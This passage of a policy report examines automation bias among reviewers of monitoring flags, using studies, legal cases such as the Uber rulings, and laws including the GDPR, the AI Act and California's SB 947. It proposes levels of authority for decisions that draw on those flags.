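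Participants who had to enter the right figure to reject one let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have discouraged good and bad overrides alike. If the same happened in monitoring, reviewers would overturn fewer false flags, and the workers affected would not benefit from reviewers leaving more true flags alone.

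Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on effort. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% when spotting the mistake required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Similarly, a manager would presumably notice a warning addressed to someone on holiday, but might well miss that the software had counted a permitted break as idleness.

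Beck and colleagues had also surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more figures that were correct. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The second result seems to conflict with the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour, though three tables may be too few to have that effect.

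According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify independently. If so, reviewers will defer most on questions they can no longer check, such as whether a driver was drowsy twenty minutes ago.

### Following the system feels safer

A reviewer who cancels a flag that turns out to be true leaves a record of overruling a warning. If the reviewer confirms a false flag, the mistake looks like the system's, and often nobody discovers it. A reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble therefore has a reason to confirm a flag regardless of whether it is true.

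There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the others. In the simulator experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But Skitka asked them about this afterwards, when those who had done badly may have wanted an excuse. In a second experiment, with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Each member of a pair may have left the checking to the other as well as to the aid.

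Overruling the system is sometimes the safer choice for the reviewer. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. One plausible reason is that the public will blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but will rarely learn that a detained defendant would have done no harm. If that is right, reviewers lean towards whichever mistake is less likely to be held against them. For gun or sepsis alerts, that would mean acting on the alert. But the safety staff in Baltimore County cancelled the alert about the student, so reviewers can evidently resist this pressure.

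### Doctors with faulty advice

Training does not necessarily protect professionals against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

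About 70% of doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was error-free. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors with faulty advice scored roughly 28 points lower on those cases.

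This is good evidence that a short course doesn't make doctors immune to bad advice. It doesn't show that they would have done better with no advice, because the comparison group had good advice and no group worked alone. Some of the gap may exist because doctors missed out on good advice, rather than because bad advice misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure their unaided accuracy. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice greatly increased their chance of making the right decision.

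Other recent studies report much lower rates, partly because their counting methods differ. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from a wrong answer to a correct one in 29. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong answer, but it seemed to make these errors larger.

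*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted a harmful error from it in 12. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the ones in which the model was wrong. A hospital that wants to know how well pathologists work as a check on the model needs the 10% figure, because the 0.2% also depends on how rarely the model is wrong.

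### Experts doing their own jobs

Some researchers suspect that experiments overstate automation bias because participants have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowdworkers paid by the task also have an incentive to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used experts on work suited to them. Other studies of that type did find a bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

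The count is small, and the difference has other possible explanations. Most of the studies that found a bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than interpreting an image. An experiment with few participants can also easily miss a real effect. Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and many of them followed wrong suggestions. But they had no real patient, so the stakes may protect people more than expertise does.

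The best evidence from real decisions comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault that had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. They could later work out which scores the tool should have shown.

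Reports with the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home were labelled "mandatory". Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate these reports, yet they investigated only 66% of them, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the scoring fault. Staff were even better at catching errors when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated reports that had been scored too low led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

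These trained staff were making real decisions about children, and they clearly did not just follow the score. However, they were much better at noticing danger that the tool had underestimated than at noticing false alarms. When a score was too high, they responded differently only at the very top of the scale. This is less encouraging for monitored people, because a false flag is the error they have most reason to fear. The 57% is also hard to interpret, because staff investigated around 45% of all reports and most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, so many of the wrongly labelled families might have received a visit anyway.

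De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two features of the job helped staff resist the tool's errors. Staff could open the underlying records, where the information was still correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either suggestion. If they are right, a warehouse manager who can check a scanner's flag only against the scanner's own log would find it hard to resist the flag, as would anyone hired after the software arrived.

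### Selective reliance

Reviewers may also trust a system more about some people than about others. In selective reliance, a reviewer follows a flag when it fits what they already believe about a person, often because of a stereotype, and questions it when it doesn't. The public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". Because the reviewer still questions some flags, they may appear to be exercising independent judgement.

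The main evidence comes from US courts. Green cites several studies in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe one of these studies, in which Kentucky judges overruled low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more, so some of the gap came from differences between courts rather than from individual judges treating defendants differently.

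Allegheny County did not show the same pattern. After staff began using the tool, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger rise for white children. The investigation rate for these reports did not vary with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood. Selective reliance is therefore not inevitable, and we can't use evidence about judges to estimate how often managers do it with productivity flags.

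A manager's bias in cancelling flags might easily go unnoticed at work. Suppose a system raises 100 false flags about younger workers and 100 about older ones. A manager who assumes that older people are slow cancels 60 of the flags about younger workers and 20 of those about older workers. The overall cancellation rate of 40% may look respectable in an annual report, but a false flag about an older worker is twice as likely to stand as one about a younger worker.

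### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green concludes from such evidence that governments should stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard against bad algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can overrule the system, understands it and does not rely on it too heavily.

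In Green's view, little evidence supports any of these requirements. Organisations can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by giving a human a token role. People with real discretion tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases, as the judges did. Requiring them to understand the system doesn't solve this, because explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

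The second part of Green's argument is that when everyone believes in the safeguard anyway, agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have to improve or reject, and responsibility moves from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. In Green's example, police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology immediately blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. The operators are again in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but here the oversight policy helps put them there.

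Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is appropriate and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Some uses would be banned. For others, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion.

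The evidence on overrides is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green mentions the Allegheny study only briefly, and Vaccaro and colleagues later found that adding a person improves results when the person is already better than the AI. Green's argument is strongest when reviewers have to second-guess a prediction the system makes better than they do, and weaker when they only have to check a fact the system never had, such as whether a workstation is jammed.

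Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, for example by having people make a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's, but leaves open how much it could help. Even perfect reviewers would not justify a system that should not exist, and their success might make the system harder to object to. This seems right, and it is why checking individual flags can't replace deciding whether to monitor people at all.

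Public approval of a monitoring system does not replace human review of its alerts. Even if a school district holds a public hearing before buying gun-detection software, somebody still has to check the image when the software flags a student two years later. Green does not want to remove reviewers, so public approval and human review are compatible. Private employers are a harder problem because they have no electorate to approve their plans. Some have a works council or a union, but many have neither.

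The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for placing this duty on the provider, because some causes of the bias lie with the deployer, which organises the reviewers' work. They also doubt that the duty will be easy to enforce, because proving bias usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

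Teaching people about these errors seems to help somewhat. In Skitka's second experiment, students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* instead starts from the premise that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and examines how democratic institutions can compensate for these failings.

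### When the monitored person believes the flag

Nearly all of this research is about reviewers, and very little examines whether monitored people defer to flags about themselves, though the same mechanisms could well apply to them. A driver who feels tired may carry on because no alarm has sounded. A patient who feels worse may say nothing because the monitor shows normal readings, or a worker may accept that they were idle for eleven minutes because the log records it and they can't remember otherwise.

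Monitored people have an advantage over reviewers because they directly experienced what happened. How much this protects them from automation bias probably depends on the question. Someone who spent ten minutes waiting for a mechanic is unlikely to doubt it because of scanner data. For drowsiness, or a few idle minutes on an ordinary afternoon, the system may even be more reliable than the person's own account. This would be difficult to study at work, because a worker who agrees with a flag may privately think it is wrong but not want to argue with a manager.

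If monitored people defer to the system, asking for their account will catch fewer errors than it appears to. For example, a manager who half believes a flag asks the worker about it. The worker half believes it too and apologises. The manager then records the apology as confirmation, even though both of them were relying on the same log.

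## Deciding what the system may decide and what stays with people

A manager and a worker can both trust the same faulty log, so a deployer should decide in advance what the organisation may do based on a flag. One scanner log in an Amazon warehouse could lead to advice, a written warning or dismissal. A single rule for the whole system would be too strict for some of these decisions and too lax for others, so the deployer has to consider each one separately.

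### Listing the decisions

The deployer starts by writing down every decision that a flag could influence, including decisions nobody plans to use it for. A manager with productivity figures may well use them to decide who is promoted, who gets the good shifts and who is made redundant first. Such uses are easier to rule out before managers depend on them.

The list should also cover what other software does automatically once a decision is recorded. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, describes a software developer whose employer's system terminated him because of an error in its data. The system also locked him out of the office and his workstation without any human intervention. By the time the employer resolved the mistake, he had missed three weeks of work without pay. An employer that asks only who decides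 on dismissals could easily overlook the automatic removal of building and computer access.

Small decisions can make larger ones more likely, as warnings made dismissals more likely at Staten Island, so the deployer should take the risk of dismissal into account when judging a warning.

### Five levels of authority

For each decision on the list, the deployer then chooses one of five levels:

- Inform only. The flag goes to the monitored person and nobody else sees it.
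- Advise. The flag goes to a reviewer, who may use or ignore it in work they would be doing anyway, such as a nurse's round.
- Reviewer decides. Nothing happens to the monitored person until a named reviewer has looked at the evidence and recorded a decision.
- Agreement. Nothing happens until the monitored person or a representative agrees.
- Forbidden. The organisation does not use the flag for this decision at all.

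Four criteria help to determine whether the system or a person should make a decision. The first is severity, meaning what the monitored person loses if the flag is false and what others lose if it is true and nobody acts. The second is reversibility. Deployers may overestimate it by treating reinstatement as a complete remedy, when a driver who gets an account back has still lost the fares in between. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey comes from a campaigning organisation and relies on workers' own accounts.

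The time available for a decision is the time before somebody comes to harm, which may be much longer than the employer would like to take. Dismissals are rarely urgent, since an employer worried about a worker can usually suspend them on full pay while it investigates.

The last criterion is where the missing information can be found. If the monitored person has it, the reviewer has to hear from them before deciding. If it is in a maintenance log, the reviewer needs access to that log. Sometimes nobody has it, as when a manager wants to know whether a driver was drowsy twenty minutes ago. In that case, the flag is too weak to support a severe penalty.

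A decision that is severe or hard to undo should require at least a reviewer. Lack of time can justify acting at once, but only on the part that cannot wait. The criteria leave out accuracy because it mainly affects how often mistakes happen, while they concern how much harm each mistake does and who could catch it. Accuracy still matters when choosing between levels. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tends to make results worse when the system performs better than the person, so a reviewer who has no information beyond what the system has may be little help.

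### A tip, a pay cut, a dismissal and an emergency stop

| Decision | Cost of a false flag | Can it be undone? | Time available | Who has the missing facts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching tip | Slight annoyance | Nothing to undo | Plenty | The worker | Inform only |
| Pay cut | Lost income | Mostly, with back pay | Days or weeks | The worker; maintenance records | Agreement on the rule; reviewer decides each case |
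| Dismissal | Loss of livelihood | Only in part | Weeks | The worker, colleagues, records | Forbidden on a flag alone; otherwise reviewer decides |
| Emergency stop | Short interruption | Yes, by restarting | Seconds | Often nobody who can act in time | System acts; reviewer decides what follows |

A coaching tip is harmless only as long as it stays with the worker. Once a manager's dashboard shows how many tips each worker has ignored, the tips become evidence for discipline, and the deployer has to decide again what the system may decide about them and what stays with people.

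Cutting a worker's pay for idle time involves two decisions. The rule that turns idle minutes into lost pay applies to everybody, so workers' representatives should have to agree to it. A reviewer should settle whether a particular worker was idle, because that is a question of fact. Individual workers can rarely refuse such a rule, so an employer whose staff have no representative would do better to keep monitoring data out of pay. Employers can fairly reply that piece rates and commission have always tied pay to recorded output, but a count of finished parcels leaves less room for error than a guess about what somebody was doing between two scans.

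The rules should forbid dismissing a worker solely because the system flagged them. A reviewer should hear the worker first, then decide based on at least some evidence from outside the system. The reviewer should be free to reject a dismissal without having to explain a low dismissal rate to a superior. Dismissal should not require the worker's agreement, because hardly anyone would give it and the requirement would amount to a ban on dismissals.

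An emergency stop doesn't fit any of the five levels, because the system has to act before a person can. If a camera detects a hand close to a saw blade, the system should cut the power without waiting for a reviewer, because a false alarm stops production for only a few seconds, while a delay could result in the loss of a hand. A reviewer should decide afterwards whether to record the incident as carelessness.

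This reasoning depends on the stop being safe and easy to undo. A lorry that braked by itself on a motorway might cause an accident, which is a reason to sound an alarm instead. Sending armed police to a school is urgent too, but it is neither safe nor reversible, and in Baltimore County the staff had time to check the image. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains a similar compromise for British law enforcement. Authorities can omit the usual safeguards for an automated decision where, for example, public security requires it, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

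Hospitals often combine levels without thinking of them as levels. A sepsis alert advises a clinician, the clinician decides what treatment to offer, and a patient who is well enough to choose can refuse it. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that a new Californian law keeps licensed healthcare workers as the decision makers in clinical settings.

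### What the law counts as a human decision

A deployer can give people more authority than the law requires, but not less. In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI. It generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A dismissal clearly has such effects, and most pay cuts would too, so the GDPR usually requires a reviewer to decide both.

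The word "solely" lets employers get round the rule by having somebody click a button. The researcher Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. The EU's Court of Justice made this workaround harder in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Adams-Prassl reads the judgment to mean that a decision can still be automated if the person who makes it draws strongly on an automated output. If courts apply this reasoning to workplaces, a productivity score that managers nearly always follow could itself count as the automated decision. However, the judgment gives no figure for how often a person must depart from a score, so employers can't be sure how much human judgement is enough.

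The UK has moved away from this model. The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. A deployer may now make most decisions this way, provided that it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or trade union membership.

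Under data protection law, a British employer could therefore let a system dismiss someone and offer human review afterwards, though employment law might still make the dismissal unfair. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

The ICO, the British regulator, explains the test in *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on its work with employers that use automated recruitment tools. A person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without properly considering whether it is appropriate does not count.

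In one of the ICO's cases, a tool scores job candidates red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can see every candidate's score and answers and is trained to review them all, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, so they are solely automated decisions even though a person clicked on each one.

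The test therefore applies to each decision rather than to the system. A warehouse manager with 40 flags might look carefully into the ten that concern trusted workers and sign the other 30. Only those ten workers would have had meaningful human involvement. An auditor who asked only whether managers review flags would probably miss the difference.

The ICO also rejects the argument that a decision had human involvement because people helped to design the tool. Design happens long before a decision about a particular person, so it can't change that person's result. For the same reason, an employer's consultation with staff about a system, however good, doesn't turn a later automatic warning into a human decision.

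Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were using them to make solely automated decisions. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. In March 2026, the ICO began consulting on its wider guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which it says will inform a statutory code of practice.

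A reviewer can pass this legal test and still be wrong much of the time. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment looked at every image and were free to disagree, yet many followed wrong suggestions. The test is much more likely to expose reviewers who don't look than those who look but are swayed by the flag.

### Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as human involvement, in cases drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. The drivers wanted information on automated decisions about them, and Uber replied that people took part in those decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Uber judgment, the company said that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków investigated manually whenever they received a signal of possible fraud. The court found nothing to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic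 act". It also had no examples or figures showing what had happened to drivers after an initial warning and a temporary block.

The dispute over Amazon's Baltimore warehouse left the same gap in the evidence. A company that wants to prove its reviewers make real decisions needs to record how often they overrule the system, starting before anybody sues. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, adds that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused three plaintiffs' requests, but that a fourth plaintiff had not sufficiently shown a wrongful refusal.

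The drivers in the Ola case also asked about smaller matters, which WageIndicator lists as their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated rides. Across the two companies, the court treated ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings, fraud scores and deactivations as automated decisions. Ride allocation determines a driver's income for the day, though a deployer drawing up its list might easily have regarded it as routine administration.

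In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. Drivers with low customer ratings could lose their accounts temporarily or, if the ratings stayed low, permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the temporary blocks counted as automated decisions too, because no human took part and a blocked driver can't earn through the app.

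The second half of that reasoning is a caution against treating suspension as a harmless temporary measure. A platform has some reason to act quickly against fraud, since a dishonest driver could keep overcharging passengers during a review. But it could avoid much of that risk by withholding the disputed payments and having someone look at the case the same day.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes an Uber spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. The policies may include them, but the regulator's finding concerns what happened in these deactivations. The regulator also says Uber has since stopped the violations.

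### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

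These duties do not bind employers yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU adopted that summer delayed them until 2 December 2027 for workplace systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028, which is likely to matter for some hospital devices. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that not every AI system used in employment or education is high-risk. A tool that runs on simple rules may fall outside the Act altogether, as Amazon's count of idle minutes might, but the GDPR would still cover it.

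Adams-Prassl criticises the Act, a product safety law, for failing to give individuals meaningful rights. A worker may benefit from an "ignore" button on the manager's screen but can't make the manager press it. Workers depend on the GDPR or employment law for that.

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may suspend or dismiss people who work through apps. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and consult their representatives before changing those systems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three of the 27 that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the others were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

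A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it. So a courier in Berlin whose account an app has deactivated still has to rely mainly on Article 22, as the Uber drivers did.

### Inferring emotions

The AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools has applied since February 2025, and the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect it. The criteria help to explain why legislators banned this use instead of requiring a reviewer. If a system classifies a call-centre worker's voice as resentful, the reviewer has no record to check that result against, and the worker can only deny it.

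The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes, and the Act's introductory notes treat fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. As an example of what the ban does not cover, they mention detecting fatigue in professional drivers to prevent accidents. An employer could therefore be allowed to use a camera to detect drooping eyelids but not to detect boredom. Anger is a harder case, because an employer could argue that angry drivers crash more often. A deployer that relies on the safety exception should at least keep the results out of appraisals, because using them there would make its safety argument hard to believe.

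California has passed similar restrictions. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), Assembly Bill 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system. Another new law generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, though it would presumably still allow a warehouse scanner to count a trip to the bathroom as idle time.

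### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the best known of the Californian laws, on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version the year before. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision.

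The independence of a human review depends on what the reviewer may use as corroboration, and published summaries disagree about what that includes. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says the reviewer uses additional information, such as managers' evaluations and personnel files. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) first states the rule correctly, but then says employers will need somebody to look at evaluations, files, peer reviews and witness interviews.

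The final text requires less than this. The reviewer may use either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system) or other relevant supporting information. The evaluations and interviews are only examples of the latter. As worded, the law therefore lets a reviewer corroborate a flag with the system's own data.

A worker's lawyer could answer that to corroborate something normally means to confirm it from a separate source, and that a court should read the law that way. The bill's history weakens this argument. The version that the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment analysed in June 2026 required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, and required employers to tell the worker that the investigation had taken place. Legislators removed both requirements before the final vote.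 No court has interpreted the law yet.

At an Amazon warehouse, a manager could apparently comply by opening the scanner's log and finding the same 48-minute gap that produced the flag. This check has some value. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that staff in Allegheny County may have resisted faulty risk scores because the records behind them were still correct. But it can only reveal the software's miscalculations. If the scanner never recorded that the workstation was jammed, the manager will find nothing in the log that contradicts the flag.

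Another clause helps workers more by barring employers from using an output that the reviewer finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A log that leaves out a jammed workstation is surely incomplete. However, the law doesn't require the reviewer to ask the worker before deciding. The worker receives the decision together with a written notice that a system was primarily used and that a human corroborated its output. Employees can then ask for a description of their own data, whereas the June version would have given them a copy of the last twelve months of it.

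The law does not define "primarily", so employers have an incentive to say that the manager's opinion came first and the score second. As a partial safeguard, once somebody has shown that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

Workers can't bring that case themselves. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) confirms that enforcement is up to the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is unlikely to worry a large employer by itself, although CDF Labor Law says the commissioner can also order remedies such as reinstatement. The June version would have let workers and their unions sue, restricted the use of individual workers' data to set pay, and covered independent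 contractors, whom the final law leaves out. The final law still forbids employers to use a system to break labour or civil rights laws, to infer protected characteristics such as race or disability, or to predict and punish workers' exercise of their legal rights. But its rules on human review and notice cover only discipline and dismissal, so they may not cover a formula that pays slower workers less.

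An employer in California could therefore satisfy the law with a check that would rarely catch the most common kind of false flag. For the review to work, the employer should require at least one piece of evidence that didn't come from the system. Talking to the worker would often be the easiest way to get it.

### Employers' objections

Business groups opposed SB 947 throughout. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment that the bill would raise costs for employers and consumers, and that any misstep would lead to expensive litigation "for even the smallest of employers". The coalition acknowledged concerns about dismissals based only on automated tools but said the bill was not tailored to them. It also argued that the bill would discourage the development of tools that can help combat bias in decisions.

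The objection about litigation was reasonable in June but is much weaker now, because individual workers can no longer sue. The complaint that the bill went well beyond dismissal and discipline is also much weaker, since legislators dropped the restrictions on pay and the general ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour. Compliance is still a burden, because an employer has to find out which of its tools the law covers, and the definition is broad enough to include much ordinary analytics software. A small firm that rents its scheduling program may struggle to get the answer from the vendor.

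The lobbying letter's argument about bias deserves serious attention. Managers have prejudices of their own, and a rule that treats everybody's idle minutes alike may be fairer than a supervisor with favourites. Research on selective reliance shows that requiring a human decision gives those favourites their advantage back. But managers can also show favouritism under an automated system, in choosing whose flags to excuse. An employer worried about bias should compare the results for different groups of workers, which it can do whether or not a person makes the final decision.

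The unions that sponsored the bill cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a job-search company, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those said they let it make final decisions without human input. Online surveys like this may well produce inflated figures, and the unions had an obvious interest in the result. Even a much lower figure would mean that some employers already dismiss or discipline people automatically.

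### Banning automated dismissal

Adams-Prassl would go further than current law by prohibiting automated dismissal "in all circumstances" and requiring meaningful human involvement in every termination. This would close the exceptions in Article 22, under which an employer might argue that automation was necessary for the contract. It would also rule out the British approach of dismissing workers automatically and offering human review afterwards. Employers could still use monitoring data as evidence.

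The proposal fits the four criteria well. Losing a job is severe and only partly reversible, there is almost always time to think, and the worker often has information that the system lacks. Reviewing dismissals would also take little time. Amazon said it dismissed about 300 workers in Baltimore for low productivity over some thirteen months, or around five a week. If a manager had spent two hours on each, the whole warehouse would have needed about ten hours a week. Warnings are far more common, so reviewing them carefully would take much longer.

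Green's criticism of token human roles applies here too. How well a ban works depends on the test for meaningful involvement, and regulators can apply that test only if employers keep records of what their reviewers did.

An employer can also push someone out without dismissing them. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A rider who can no longer get shifts loses most of what a dismissed rider would, though nobody has decided to dismiss them. A ban that covered only the formal end of a contract would not apply to that system, so it also needs to cover decisions that cut off most of a person's work.

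## Consulting the people monitored before the system is bought

Deliveroo's system in Bologna treated riders who were ill like riders who simply hadn't turned up. Almost any rider could have pointed out the problem in advance. But such advice is useful only if the organisation asks for it early enough and has some reason to act on it.

### What a purchase fixes

Before signing a contract, a deployer can still pick a different product or decide not to monitor people at all. It can ask the vendor whether the software can report on teams instead of individuals, and whether workers can enter a reason for a gap in their recorded activity. After the purchase, the sensors determine what data exists and the vendor's model determines what the software measures. The deployer can usually still change thresholds, so a warehouse could raise its limit for idle time from 30 minutes to 45. But if its scanners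 can't record that a workstation jammed, changing the limit won't add that information to the log. Changing course at that point would also require whoever approved the purchase to admit a mistake.

The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents British postal and telecoms workers, wants employers to consult before they make final decisions on buying or deploying a system. CWU (2026) argues that employers should also share their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's data, and details of any automated decisions. Acas, the public body that helps resolve British workplace disputes, also advises employers to consult before making any final decision.

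Early consultation is limited because nobody has used the system yet, and a vendor's demonstration will probably not include problems such as a jammed workstation. It makes sense to consult once before the contract and again after a trial, and to pay only for the trial at first. The UK government similarly suggests a pilot, after which the employer uses workers' feedback to adjust thresholds, metrics or how managers interpret the results. But if the employer has already signed a five-year contract, the pilot can't lead to a decision not to buy the system.

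Monitoring also tends to expand after it is installed, through updates and new uses. For example, a haulage company may buy a camera to investigate collisions, and a later update may add a feature that scores drivers' attention. The company should treat the update as a new purchase and consult the drivers again, even if the update is free.

### Four degrees of influence

People may be informed about a system, consulted on it, able to negotiate over it or able to veto it.

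Information lets workers avoid breaking rules by accident, prepare a complaint or look for another job, but it doesn't by itself change the employer's decision. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives about high-risk systems, but this duty doesn't give workers a say in the decision.

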